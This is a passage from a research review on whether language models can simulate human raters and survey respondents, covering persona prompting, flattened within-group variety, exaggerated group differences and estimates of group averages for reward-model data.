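Piot and Parapar's design makes the human groups' views look more clear-cut than they are. A majority vote conceals disagreement inside each group, and dropping all "unsure" labels removed some of the ambiguity that a simulated pool would have to reproduce. But a group's majority could rest on as few as two people, and two random pairs of women would also disagree about some comments. The true difference between men's and women's views is therefore probably smaller than the kappa of 0.649 implies, so Llama's 0.258 is probably even further from the true human value. The comparison of liberals and conservatives uses only 96 comments, so a kappa near 0.2 has a standard error of about 0.1, which is still far too small to explain the gap from 0.812.

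### Judgments of AI outputs

In *Annotation alignment*, Movva, Koh and Pierson (2024) tested GPT-4 on chatbot replies, which are closer than social media texts to what a developer wants rated. They used the 350 DICES conversations and 112 of their raters. GPT-4's safe-or-unsafe verdicts correlated at 0.59 with the share of people who called each reply unsafe. The median human rater reached 0.51, and the average of three people reached 0.72.

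Movva and colleagues had no success using GPT-4 to predict the differences between groups. They named two groups and asked it which had found the reply more unsafe. When it compared White raters with Black, Asian or Latino raters, its predictions had almost no correlation with the real gaps. It did no better when the researchers compared the conversations with the largest gaps, over 20 percentage points, with those where the gap was less than 3. Asking GPT-4 for one group's rating didn't help either, because it usually gave the same rating as when no group was named.

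GPT-4 is now an old model, and the human data would have limited any model's score, because with only about two dozen raters in a group, many of the gaps that GPT-4 failed to predict were partly chance. Movva and colleagues also found that DICES was too small to show whether GPT-4 agreed more with some groups than with others. Raters of the same race and gender often varied as much in their agreement with GPT-4 as raters in the whole pool did.

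*Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) introduced DIVE, a larger dataset of human judgments about the harmfulness of AI-generated images. Its 637 raters came from 30 combinations of gender, age group and ethnicity, and each of its 1,000 prompt-image pairs received 20 to 30 ratings. The group differences were real but modest. A randomly chosen Black rater had a 57% chance of giving a higher harm score than a White one, and a woman had a 55% chance of scoring higher than a man, where 50% would mean no difference. Some narrower groups stood out more. Black raters from Generation Z, for example, agreed with one another 1.39 times as much as they did with everyone else.

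Rastogi and colleagues then had a small model, a 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma, rate the same images. They measured how well it ranked them with Kendall's tau, a correlation that is 1 when two raters order the items identically and 0 when their orders are unrelated. Tau averaged 0.024 without demographic information and 0.23 with it. Adding example ratings to the prompt made almost no further difference.

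Most of the gain from adding demographic profiles may have nothing to do with demographics. Without a profile, the model's ratings had almost no relation to people's (a tau of 0.024). With profiles, tau was similar for every ethnic group, from 0.217 for Black raters to 0.247 for Latino raters. We would expect this if telling the model to play any rater at all improved its ratings. Swapping the profiles between groups would show whether their content mattered. Even a good simulation would have trouble predicting single ratings, because people agreed only weakly with one another (0.24 on a different scale, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The low tau therefore doesn't prove that the simulation was bad.

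None of these rating studies used one of the strongest current models, so their numbers are best read as examples of how profiles can fail.

### How the wording of a profile changes the result

A researcher can give a model the same identity in many ways, and the choice affects the simulated group. Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, compared nine kinds of prompt on five open models, pairing three ways of assigning an identity with three ways of describing it. The prompt told the model to be a person, asked it to think of a person, or presented the identity as answers in an interview. It described the identity by naming the group directly ("a Hispanic woman"), filling in categories such as race and gender, or using only a title and surname ("Ms. Garcia").

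When the models described themselves, the interview format and the surnames led them to use fewer words that marked out a group, such as "resilience" for Black personas and "heritage" for other non-White personas. Most models' descriptions also became more varied. The effect on survey answers was smaller. OLMo-2-7B came closest to people's answers. When the prompt named the group, its average distance from the group's real answers fell from 0.14 with a direct instruction to 0.12 with an interview, compared with 0.25 for random answers. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B did worse than random, but Llama was still good at picking each group's most common answer. It scored badly because it was overconfident, giving a single answer a probability above 99.9% in 88% of cases.

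Even when Occhipinti and colleagues repeated their tests in an interview format, adding a profile made the instruction-tuned models' ratings less like those of all 16 groups on average. This doesn't quite contradict the result from Lutz and colleagues, who compared different ways of giving a model an identity, on survey questions. Occhipinti and colleagues compared an interview that gave an identity with one that gave none, on ratings of texts. An interview may well be the best way to state an identity, even in a task where stating one makes the model's ratings less like people's.

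The amount of detail in a persona can change the result even more than the format does. Piot and Parapar gave Llama 3.1 8B three versions of its male and female personas. Kappa between the simulated men and women was 0.258 with only a label, 0.579 with a few sentences about how the identity shaped the person's values, and 0.937 with a longer biography. The human kappa was 0.649, so the few sentences came closest, while the biography nearly removed the gender difference. Apart from the label, the biography was identical for men and women and described both as having become sensitive to demeaning language after encountering it, which could explain why they converged. Switching to the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama had a similar effect, giving a kappa of 0.898 with only the label.

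A developer who already had the human figure for the gap between men and women could use this sensitivity to tune a prompt until the simulated gap matched it. Nothing suggests that the same wording would give the right gap for race or for a different kind of text.

### Too little variety within groups, too much distance between them

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) argue in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* that demographic personas misportray groups, resembling what outsiders think of a group more than what its members say about themselves. They also argue that models flatten groups by making their members too alike.

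Wang and colleagues tested whether models' personas answer more like members of a group or like outsiders imitating it. They collected free-text answers from 3,200 people covering 16 identities. Some answered as themselves, and others imitated a group they didn't belong to. The researchers then compared both sets of answers with those of personas from four models. On what it is like to have a given identity in America, personas of White people were closer to the imitations in 23 of 24 comparisons, personas of people with impaired vision in 18, and personas of non-binary people in 16. Asked about immigration as someone with impaired vision, GPT-4 wrote about not being able to see the crowds at the border. The researchers attribute this to the training text, which seldom records who wrote it. When a text does mention an identity, the writer may well not share it.

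Misportrayal didn't appear in the tasks closest to rating, such as saying whether a message is toxic, because identity made little difference to people's or models' answers there. Flattening appeared on every question and in all four models. In 100 answers sorted into five categories, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 typically covered only three. At a temperature of 1.4, GPT-4 became incoherent, but its answers were still less varied in meaning than people's. Wang and colleagues attribute flattening to training on text prediction, which they say favors likely answers over rare ones, but the later reward-based training is a more plausible cause.

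Flattening reduces variety within a group, but *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) found that models also exaggerate the differences between groups. The researchers gave four models the demographics of people who had answered American and international surveys, then calculated how much of the variation in answers each characteristic explained. Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in confidence in banks among real Americans, but up to 67% among simulated ones. The models also made the gaps between groups two to four times too large, and the more capable models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, were no better than an 8-billion-parameter Llama.

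Chen and colleagues describe this as the opposite of flattening, but the two errors can occur together and reinforce each other. For two groups of equal size, the share of variance that the group explains is

share = (gap/2)² / ((gap/2)² + variance within each group)

Suppose the answers within each group have a standard deviation of 1 and the groups' means are 0.25 apart. Differences between groups then account for 1.5% of the variance, as they did for banks. If a simulation keeps the gap between the means but cuts the standard deviation within each group to 0.25, that share rises to 20%. If it also triples the gap, the share reaches 69%. Tripling the gap alone would raise it to only 12%. A very high share can therefore come mostly from a loss of variety within groups, so researchers need to report the gap between groups and the spread within them separately.

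*LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) names the two halves of this pattern, high diversity across groups and low diversity within them. The pattern can be hard to see in a pool as a whole because the excess distance between groups makes up for some of the missing variety within them. A developer can test for it by calculating the variance ratio within groups and dividing the simulated gap between groups by the human gap. The pattern is present if the first ratio is below 1 and the second is above 1.

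When simulated raters judge texts and AI outputs, their ratings nearly always vary too little, but the gaps between demographic groups can be too large, too small or in the wrong direction. The men and women simulated by Llama 8B disagreed too much about hate speech, while those simulated by Llama 70B hardly disagreed at all. GPT-4's ratings on the DICES dataset depended little on the demographic group it was given. In Occhipinti and colleagues' study, instruction-tuned models exaggerated the racial gap on one task and reversed it on another.

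If every simulated gap between groups were twice its real size, a developer could correct them by halving them all, but rescaling can't fix a gap that points the wrong way. *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) compared how people and models interpret ambiguous stimuli, and found that people's stereotypes exaggerate real differences, while models' stereotypes can be unrelated to them. Asking a model for a group's average may avoid part of the problem, since *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) argues that the average is easier to predict than the group's individual members.

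Chance also inflates the human gaps when groups are small. If half of each population would call a reply unsafe, samples of 24 people from each will still differ by about 12 percentage points on average. The simulated groups should therefore be the same size as the human ones. Otherwise, the comparison could make an accurate pool seem to erase group differences, or hide the error in a pool that exaggerates them.

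## Whether opinions hang together in simulated people as they do in real ones

A simulated pool can match the human distribution on every item even when few of its raters answer as a real person would. Suppose 50% of people object to a mildly racist joke and 70% object to a harsher version, and hardly anyone objects to the mild version but accepts the harsh one. A pool that draws each answer independently can reproduce both percentages exactly, but 15% of its raters (0.5 × 0.3) will object only to the mild version. With ten such pairs of jokes, about 80% of the simulated raters will do this at least once.

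Correlations between judgments matter when a reward model has to find clusters of raters with similar preferences, because they are the only evidence that a cluster exists. If the correlations in a simulated pool are too weak, as with the coin-flippers described earlier, there are no clusters to find, and if they are too strong, the model may find two opposed groups where people actually hold many mixtures of views.

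Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, compared respondents' full sets of answers instead of single answers. They used 100 questions from the World Values Survey and 100 from the American National Election Studies, all put to Americans. For each real respondent, they found the simulated respondent with the most similar answers and measured the distance between the two. They took the 95th percentile of these distances, which reflects the people who are hardest to match, and divided it by the same figure for real people compared with one another. The resulting score is 1 if the simulated pool matches real respondents as well as another human sample would, and higher scores are worse.

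| Source of simulated respondents | World Values Survey | Election Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Six language models | 1.20–1.28 | 1.28–1.37 |
| The same models, corrected to match the human distribution on each question | 1.13–1.15 | 1.18–1.23 |
| Independent draws from the human distribution on each question | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Gaussian copula | 1.04 | 1.09 |

A Gaussian copula is a statistical model that reproduces the distribution of each answer and the correlations between pairs of answers. Kumagae and Kaneko fitted both the copula and the independent draws to the people they were scored on, which gave these methods an advantage over the language models. Even so, the language models did worse than the independent draws, which ignore every connection between a person's answers. Larger models, more reasoning or a full record of the simulated person's earlier answers sometimes closed that gap,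 but no language model did as well as the copula.

### How far one opinion predicts another

Political scientists use the word "constraint" to mean how well one of a person's opinions predicts the others. Researchers can measure it from a table of correlations. In this invented example, higher answers are more liberal on all four questions.

| | Abortion | Same-sex marriage | Taxes | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
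| Abortion | 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Same-sex marriage | 0.6 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Taxes | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Welfare | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 |

The first principal component is the weighted sum of the answers that captures the most variation between people. The four weights are equal, so the component is a general left–right score. With equal weights, its share of the variance is the average of the 16 numbers in the table, 50%. It would be 25% if the answers were unrelated and 100% if each answer completely determined the others. The second component is the difference between a person's social and economic views, and it accounts for another 30%. People who are liberal on abortion but conservative on taxes, or the reverse, have extreme scores on it.

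Suppose a simulation raises the 0.6 correlations to 0.8 and the 0.2 correlations to 0.6. The first component's share rises to 75% and the second's falls to 15%. Most simulated people are now liberal or conservative about everything, and the mixed types are rare.

Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, found this pattern when comparing 28 language models with Americans who answered 52 attitude questions in the 2024 General Social Survey. The first component explained substantially more of the variance among demographic personas than among people, and the smaller components that distinguish mixed types were missing. A measure based on the determinant of the correlation table gave the same result. The determinant is 1 when no answers are related and 0 when at least one answer can be calculated exactly from the others. In the invented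 example, it falls from 0.38 to 0.07.

Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, simulated respondents to three American surveys, using personas that included party and ideology. The simulated respondents' opinions on unrelated subjects, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as real people's. The highest figure came from GPT-6.1-Sol, a frontier model, but it answered all of a persona's questions in one go, which may have made its answers more consistent. Correcting the distribution of answers to each question to match the human one still left the correlations 1.5 and 2.4 times as strong as among real people in two tests on one of the surveys.

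Bang and colleagues connect this to the political scientist Philip Converse's 1964 argument that most citizens form opinions issue by issue and only people who follow politics closely have consistent ideologies. The simulated public, by contrast, consists almost entirely of ideologues. The excess consistency also extends beyond politics. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), an audit based on four questionnaires with 68 items in all, reports an average correlation between items of 0.22 among 263 people and 0.36 for the median language model.

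### The typical answer for a profile

Suchecki and Florès (2026) offer an explanation in *Answering the persona, not the person*. They took 14,000 people from the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries, and built a persona for each person from 31 facts: the person's country, nine circumstances such as age and health, and 21 personal values, such as how much the person cares about following rules. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini then answered 15 other questions as that person, on subjects from immigration to religion. Suchecki and Florès asked each question separately, so the models could not see their earlier answers and make later ones consistent with them.

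The researchers used regression to work out how much of each answer the 31 facts predicted. The first three rows of the table are in units of the human variance.

| | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variance | 1 | 0.872 | 0.615 |
| Variance the persona predicts | 0.192 | 0.617 | 0.468 |
| Variance the persona doesn't predict | 0.808 | 0.255 | 0.147 |
| Effective number of dimensions | 9.67 | 5.03 | 5.31 |

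Suchecki and Florès call this over-determination: the persona determines the simulated answer far more than the same facts determine a real person's answer. It can occur even when simulated answers vary widely. Gemini's answers varied more than people's on six of the 15 questions, but the extra variation followed the persona. Noise in the human answers can't easily explain the gap, because it would have to make up more than three-quarters of the variation in a typical human answer.

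The last row of the table gives the number of independent patterns in the 15 answers. This number is the square of the sum of the components' variances, divided by the sum of the squared variances, so it would be 15 if the answers were unrelated. In the invented example above, it falls from 2.8 to 1.7.

The models relied heavily on whichever fact about the persona was closest in meaning to the question. On personal responsibility for climate change, caring about nature accounted for 62% of the variation that the persona predicted in GPT-5-mini's answers. It accounted for 25% in people's answers, for which country was more predictive. If a model uses the same few values to answer many questions, those answers will be correlated. When Suchecki and Florès removed the three most influential facts for each question from the prompt, about half of the predictable variation disappeared, and GPT-5-mini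 relied more on some of the remaining facts.

The researchers then tested whether simulated answers are closer than real ones to the answer expected for a person's profile. They estimated that expected answer from other people's answers and measured the average squared distance from it. At first the distances were similar, at 0.808 for people's own answers, 0.829 for Gemini's and 0.773 for GPT-5-mini's. Much of the models' distance came from answers that were too high or too low for everybody. For example, GPT-5-mini answered "quite interested" in politics for 89% of Europeans, compared with 33% in the survey. After the researchers subtracted each model's average error on each question, the distance fell to 0.587 for Gemini and 0.434 for GPT-5-mini. The simulated answer was then closer than the real person's in 57% of cases for Gemini and 62% for GPT-5-mini. On obedience and loyalty to leaders,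 both models were still further from the expected answer than people were, because they exaggerated the differences between profiles.

Distance is weak evidence by itself, because a model that gave everyone the human average would have a distance of about 0.2 and beat both Gemini and GPT-5-mini. The correlations are more convincing. Simulated answers correlated with the expected answers at 0.59 for Gemini and 0.55 for GPT-5-mini, compared with 0.44 for real answers. But they correlated with the answers of the specific people being simulated at only 0.28 and 0.26, while the regression reached 0.44 using the same facts.

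These results suggest a simple account of how the two kinds of answer differ:

real answer = typical answer for the profile + individual part

simulated answer ≈ the model's version of the typical answer + a small random part

Two Polish women of the same age, with the same schooling and the same stated values, may still disagree about immigration because their lives have been different. The model gives both of them nearly the same answer. This also strengthens the correlations between questions. If the profile predicts the same share of two answers, and the individual parts are unrelated, then

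correlation between the answers = share predicted × correlation between the predicted parts

Suppose the profile's predictions of two answers correlate at 0.8. The profile predicts 19% of the variance in people's answers, so those answers would correlate at only 0.15. It predicts an average of 73% of the variance in GPT-5-mini's answers, which would raise the correlation to 0.58. Consistent with this account, Barrie and Cerina found that statistically removing the effect of the persona traits reduced constraint far more among the simulated respondents than among people.

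In real people, the individual parts are sometimes related too. Someone who hates being lectured may mark down preachy replies on every subject, whatever her age or race. A reward model that represents individuals has to learn this kind of pattern, and a pool of typical answers doesn't contain it.

Giving models more of a person's own answers seems to restore some of the structure. *LLMs as survey respondents* (2026) reports that when models had 50% to 80% of the answers and filled in the rest, the same groups of questions went together as in the human data. The match is probably due in part to the real answers included in the completed data.

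### Why randomness doesn't bring the person back

Running the same persona several times adds only a little variety. Suchecki and Florès had GPT-5-mini answer three times for each of 1,000 personas. The variance between runs was 0.098 in human units, about 12% of the variance among people that the profile doesn't explain.

Adding randomness can weaken the excess correlations, but it makes each simulated person less consistent. Bang and colleagues found this when they tried higher temperatures, instructions to hold mixed views, and invented life stories. When real people answered the same questions ten days apart, they moved to the other side of the scale 8% of the time. With these remedies, simulated people from one model, Qwen, did so 15% to 18% of the time. When the researchers made the same personas answer as consistently as real people do, the pattern of correlations got worse again.

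The researchers' own remedy gives each simulated person lasting quirks. The prompt specifies how interested the person is in politics and how important each of six broad values is to them. For many personas, it also describes differences from most people with similar politics, such as being somewhat more conservative on taxes. Following Converse, the researchers make personas with less interest in politics depart from their party's views more often. They then make the answers more consistent and adjust them to match published survey results for each party. On one survey, Qwen's correlation error fell to 1.65, compared with 2.15 for the best alternative at the same level of consistency. Two human samples differed by 1.10. Adding irrelevant details, such as hobbies, worked less well, so longer prompts don't explain the gain. With GPT-6.1-Sol, the method helped when the researchers adjusted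 the answers to match overall survey results, but not when they used results by party.

### Missing answers and misplaced links

If no simulated person gives an answer, it can't be linked to any other answer. In Doudkin's multiple-choice questionnaires, simulated respondents never chose about half of the possible answers. No simulated American had married, had a child or been a victim of crime in the period covered, although each of these applied to between 2.5% and 3.9% of real respondents. In Germany, no simulated respondent named government debt as an important issue, although 12% of real people did. The simulated answers are typical in the sense of the previous account, since someone with a given age, region and education most likely didn't marry that year. Doudkin's prompt had asked for what was "typical and plausible", but removing those words from the prompt for one questionnaire didn't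 change the number of missing answers.

When Doudkin asked for a probability for each answer instead, no answer was missing. But a persona that gives an answer a 5% chance may still never choose it, and separate probabilities don't show which answers the same person would give together. A developer who wants to know whether new parents judge medical advice differently would need simulated new parents, and getting their percentage right would not be enough.

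A simulation can also match the overall level of constraint but get the links between particular answers wrong. In *Tastes without distinction*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 to simulate 9,249 Americans who had said which of 17 kinds of music they liked, producing 554,940 sets of answers. They measured the link between each pair of genres with Cramér's V, the same 0-to-1 measure that Argyle and colleagues used. The average was similar for people (0.264) and the simulation (0.247), but across the 136 pairs, the human and simulated values had a correlation of only 0.06.

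| Pair of genres | People | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Blues and classic rock | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| Classical music and opera | 0.44 | 0.26 |
| Country and bluegrass | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| Hip-hop and bluegrass | 0.07 | 0.61 |
| Folk and hip-hop | 0.07 | 0.59 |

Cramér's V doesn't show the direction of a link, so the value for hip-hop and bluegrass may mean that simulated fans of one dislike the other. The link between blues and classic rock was lost because almost all the simulated people liked classic rock, so their answers about it couldn't predict much. Depending on the model, between 95% and 99% of them liked it, compared with 51% of real people.

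*Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) compared persona prompting with models trained on Reddit posts by members of ten groups. The trained models came closer to the groups' answers on individual questions, but persona prompting did slightly better on the correlations between answers to different questions, and neither matched the human pattern. The correlations were calculated from group averages, so they don't show how one person's opinions go together.

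### A test on model outputs

All of this evidence comes from surveys of opinions, values and tastes, not from ratings of AI outputs. In simulated ratings, the links between a person's judgments might be too weak instead of too strong. Party and personal values help a model predict political opinions, but demographics predict little about how someone judges a chatbot's reply. If a profile barely changes a model's judgments, its simulated raters will differ mostly by chance, which weakens those links.

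Testing whether opinions hang together in simulated people as they do in real ones requires many items rated by the same people. DICES-350 is a start, but it covers only safety and gives imprecise correlations. A better study might have 400 people choose between the same 60 pairs of new replies, which would halve the sampling error of each correlation to about 0.05. The pairs should differ in several ways, such as tone, political balance, religious content and caution about medical advice. Each person should judge some of the pairs again a week later, to separate lasting preferences from noise.

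Choices are better than scores for this purpose because habits in using a scale can look like shared opinions. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), ten people judged outputs for both harmlessness and helpfulness, and those who chose "neutral" more often on one task tended to do so on the other, with a correlation of 0.73. A study that allowed neutral answers would need to correct for this habit before looking for common preferences.

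The researchers would then simulate every participant twice, once with a separate request for each pair of replies and once with all the pairs in a single request. They would compare the size and pattern of the correlations in each version with those in the human data. The agreement between two halves of the human raters would serve as the ceiling. They should also recruit several people for each demographic profile, say 20 people for each of 20 profiles, and subtract the profile's average from every judgment. If simulated raters only return the typical answer for their profile, the correlations that remain in the human data after this subtraction will be largely absent from the simulated data.

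## Estimating a group's average instead of simulating its members

A developer who wants to know what percentage of women would call a reply toxic can ask a model for that number directly instead of simulating individual women. Researchers call this perspective-taking, whether a person or a model makes the estimate. *From Fallback to Frontline* presents the strongest case for it, arguing that a model's estimate of a group's average judgment can be more accurate than the ratings of a few real members.

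### How a biased estimate can beat an unbiased one

The goal is to estimate p, the share of a group who would call a comment toxic if every member rated it. One randomly chosen member's rating is an unbiased estimate of p, because the errors of many such raters would average out to zero. It is also very noisy, because one person can only say yes or no. Its variance is p(1 − p), which is the spread of opinion within the group.

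A model's estimate has the opposite strengths. It tends to be wrong in the same direction every time, but it changes little from one run to the next. Its expected squared error is its squared bias plus its variance, so it beats a single rating when

bias² + variance of the model's estimate < spread within the group

Suppose 40% of a group find a comment toxic. As an estimate of that share, one member's rating has an expected squared error of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, and the average of n members' ratings has an error of 0.24/n. A model with a bias of 0.25 and a variance of 0.005 has an expected squared error of 0.25² + 0.005 = 0.0675. Its estimate is therefore as accurate as the average of 0.24/0.0675, or about 3.6, raters.

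Adding squared bias to the earlier formula for correlated votes gives the error of the average of k estimates, whether they come from people or from a model:

expected squared error = bias² + γV + (1 − γ)V/k

Here V is the variance of one estimate and γ is the correlation between the errors of any two estimates. Only the last term shrinks as k grows. Randomly chosen people who give their own opinions have no bias and uncorrelated errors, which leaves V/k. Repeated runs of one model keep the same bias. In the example, even unlimited runs would leave an error of 0.0625, while four raters would reduce it to 0.06.

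The model's advantage also depends on how divided the group is. If only 5% of the group object, one rating has a variance of 0.0475, and a model with the same error of 0.0675 does worse than a single rater. Models are therefore most useful on contested items, where a few ratings are least informative.

### What a model's estimate is worth

The main test uses 120 social media comments from *Exploring the Cost-Effectiveness of Perspective Taking in Crowdsourcing Subjective Assessment* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2025). Half the comments target women and half target men, and they range from harmless to very toxic. About 54 women and 54 men rated how toxic they found each comment, and the percentage of each group who chose "toxic" or "very toxic" served as the true value. Other participants guessed those percentages without seeing the ratings. *From Fallback to Frontline* added non-binary participants,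 who gave about 15 of their own ratings per comment, and asked models for the same percentages using much the same instructions.

A single estimate from a GPT model was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own ratings. Single model estimates were also more accurate than single human guesses for all three gender groups, even when the people guessing belonged to the group. The comparison with direct ratings slightly favours the people, because the researchers drew those ratings from the pool they used to calculate the true values.

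Duan and colleagues found that people's guesses about how a group would rate comments were less accurate than the same number of direct ratings from its members, no matter how many they collected. The guesses varied less than the ratings, but people underestimated how many members would object to toxic comments and overestimated how many would object to harmless ones. Guessing was the better choice only when the budget was small and group members cost much more to recruit than guessers.

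Matching three to five raters is also a modest standard. On a comment that divides a group evenly, the standard error of the average rating is 29 percentage points with three raters, 22 with five, and 7 with 54.

The comparison also treats each comment separately, which hides a disadvantage of the model. The errors of different raters tend to cancel out over many comments, but a bias shared across comments does not. Averaged over the whole collection, the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3 12B and Ministral 3 14B misjudged women's ratings by 9 to 10 points. Asking a different randomly chosen woman to rate each comment would give the overall rate with a standard error of less than 5 points. Since a reward model learns from many items, a repeated bias could do more damage than the same amount of random error.

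Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, asked a similar question about role-played respondents. They built confidence intervals from simulated answers and looked for the largest number of answers at which the intervals still usually contained the human average. With too many answers, the interval narrows around the wrong value. By this measure, GPT-4o was worth about 58 people on American opinion questions, while all eight models tested were worth around 20 or fewer on whether pupils would answer mathematics questions correctly.

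The figure of 58 doesn't mean that role-play is more accurate than asking for percentages. The opinion questions came from published polls, and the intervals were very cautious. Under the formula used to calculate them, GPT-4o's interval would extend at least 0.36 in each direction on a scale from −1 to 1. By comparison, a real sample of 58 people would have a margin of error of about 0.15 if their answers had a standard deviation of 0.6.

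### Narrow groups, rare groups and reasoning

*From Fallback to Frontline* also used DICES-350 to test how error varies by group. In all 16 models, error rose as the target group narrowed from college-educated people to college-educated women and then to college-educated Black or Latino women. Error was also generally higher for less common groups, with higher error for Black raters than for White raters, for example. The researchers attribute this to sparse or stereotyped training text about these groups.

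Some of the increase in error probably comes from the small number of human raters. DICES-350 has about two dozen Black raters, so a narrower group may contain only a few people, and one unusually strict rater would shift its average on every conversation. Narrowing the group doesn't always raise the error. For several models, the error was lower for Generation Z men with no more than a high-school education than for Generation Z as a whole.

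Letting a model reason before it answers can make its estimate worse, as it did for predictions of disagreement in Ni and colleagues' study. The researchers read some of the reasoning and found that models often stopped estimating how many people would find a comment toxic and instead decided whether it met the definition of toxicity. For example, Qwen3 32B reasoned that non-binary people were not the target of a comment that called men trash. It estimated that 42% of them would find the comment toxic, but 89% did.

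This drift tended to lower the estimates, so its effect on accuracy depended on the model's initial estimate. Non-binary raters called 63% of comments toxic on average. Qwen3 8B estimated 79% without reasoning, and reasoning made it more accurate. Qwen3 32B was already slightly too low at 61%, and reasoning made it less accurate.

Reasoning about the audience may work better. In *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models estimate how a broad population would see a text, then whether a particular rater's background would shift that judgment, and finally whether the rater would find the text offensive. They averaged these yes-or-no predictions and compared the averages with human ratings from three datasets, including DICES.

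| Mean squared error | No profile | Profile | Profile and reasoning about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole population, prompted models | 0.191 | 0.132 | 0.128 |
| Whole population, trained models | 0.120 | 0.095 | 0.075 |
| Demographic groups, prompted models | 0.263 | 0.230 | 0.235 |
| Demographic groups, trained models | 0.198 | 0.179 | 0.181 |

Reasoning about the profile reduced the error for the whole population, most clearly in the trained models, but not for demographic groups. All three versions reasoned about the text to some extent, so the results don't show whether reasoning helps in general, though they do suggest that what the model reasons about matters. A prompt that keeps the model focused on how people would react may keep it from drifting toward applying a definition.

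### Why good averages and bad personas can coexist

These results seem to conflict with the failures of demographic profiles, which often moved models' ratings away from those of the named group. Part of the explanation is that a model can state a group's split accurately as a percentage and still give the more likely answer every time it plays a member of the group.

Meister and colleagues call this the knowledge-to-simulation gap. Having models write out 30 answers instead of stating percentages increased error by 9% for GPT-3.5 and 44% for Claude 3 Opus, although some of that increase comes from having only 30 answers. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) combines the two methods by having each simulated person state a distribution of answers instead of choosing one.

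Averages are also easier to predict than individuals. In the data that Wang and colleagues used, no single demographic characteristic explained more than 6.2% of the disagreement about a text. Suppose the individual differences that a profile can't predict have a variance of 0.22, and the profile corrects an error of 5 points (0.0025 when squared). That improvement is barely noticeable when predicting one person. Averaging 25 people reduces the variance to 0.22/25, or about 0.009, which makes the same improvement noticeable.

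A low error still doesn't show that a model can tell groups apart. For the DICES conversation about lynching, a model might give the overall rate of 59% for both Black and White raters, whose actual rates were 70% and 36%. Its squared errors would be 0.012 and 0.053, respectively. By the earlier calculation, its estimate would be about as accurate as a sample of 17 Black raters or 4 White raters, even though it missed the 34-point difference between the groups.

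Wang and colleagues' table shows signs of the same problem. Profiles reduced the error most for the whole population, whose average doesn't depend on any one rater's background. A model without profiles probably gives nearly the same yes or no for every rater of a text, so its estimated share of yes answers falls close to 0% or 100%. Any variation in the answers could bring that share closer to the truth. But Wang and colleagues report that reasoning also made the predicted shifts for particular raters more accurate, so the improvement may not be entirely general.

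*From Fallback to Frontline* directly tests whether estimates capture differences between groups. The researchers subtracted the estimated share for one group from that for another, then correlated these differences with the real ones across comments. For the difference between women and men, the correlation was 0.27 for people guessing about their own gender, 0.35 for people guessing about the other gender, and 0.34 for the best model. No model differed significantly from the people guessing about their own gender.

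For men and non-binary people, human guesses reached 0.31 and beat most of the 19 models. DeepSeek-R1 32B, for example, reached only 0.05. But the paper names only three models with a statistically significant gap, and with 19 models, some gaps of that size could arise by chance. The small number of non-binary raters also makes estimates of the real differences imprecise. Neither people nor models could predict how women and non-binary people differed.

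Asking for percentages doesn't remove stereotypes, either. When Meister and colleagues asked about interest in 235 books, models representing Democrats assigned an average of 13% to "very unlikely to read" and 25% to "very likely". The real averages were 33% and 12%. Supplying the group's actual answers about similar books greatly reduced the error.

### Whether an average is enough

A pluralistic reward model needs the distribution of opinion within a group. For a yes-or-no judgment, the group's average is enough to determine that distribution. If 60% of a group call a reply unsafe, 40% don't, and the variance is 0.24. The same is true when people choose between replies A and B, so an accurate estimate of the share who prefer A also gives the spread on that pair, without any simulated raters.

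The objection holds on a graded scale because groups with the same average rating can differ widely in the spread of their ratings, as the men and women who rated the Reddit comment about religious old men did. *From Fallback to Frontline* avoids the problem by reducing five levels of toxicity to two. A developer who needs the full scale can ask the model for the percentage of the group that would choose each level, but the model must then estimate several numbers correctly instead of one.

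Percentages for separate items can't show how people's judgments on those items are related. Suppose 60% of a group object to one reply and 50% object to another. The share who object to both could be anywhere from 10% to 50%, which means the correlation between the two judgments could range from −0.82 to 0.82. A developer could ask the model for the share who object to both, but 60 items have 1,770 pairs, and separate estimates for each pair might contradict one another. Group averages are enough for a reward model that represents each demographic group by its average preferences, but not for finding clusters of like-minded people within or across groups.

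### Whether a guess can stand in for a group's own voice

People may object to having their opinions estimated, even if the estimates are accurate. Meister and colleagues point out that basing a social science survey on participants' guesses about other people's opinions would be highly questionable. A model's guesses raise the same problem, because the people whose opinions are being estimated can't answer for themselves, dispute the wording or raise a harm that the developer hadn't considered.

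*From Fallback to Frontline* largely concedes the point, saying that its results concern statistical accuracy and that direct participation may matter more when the stakes are high or the question is one of values. It recommends using models for routine estimates, with regular checks by people, and reserving human effort for cases that need context or legitimacy. It warns that a model's consistency can entrench a wrong estimate. Duan and colleagues likewise reject replacing direct ratings with guesses, and say that people should rate for themselves when the budget allows.

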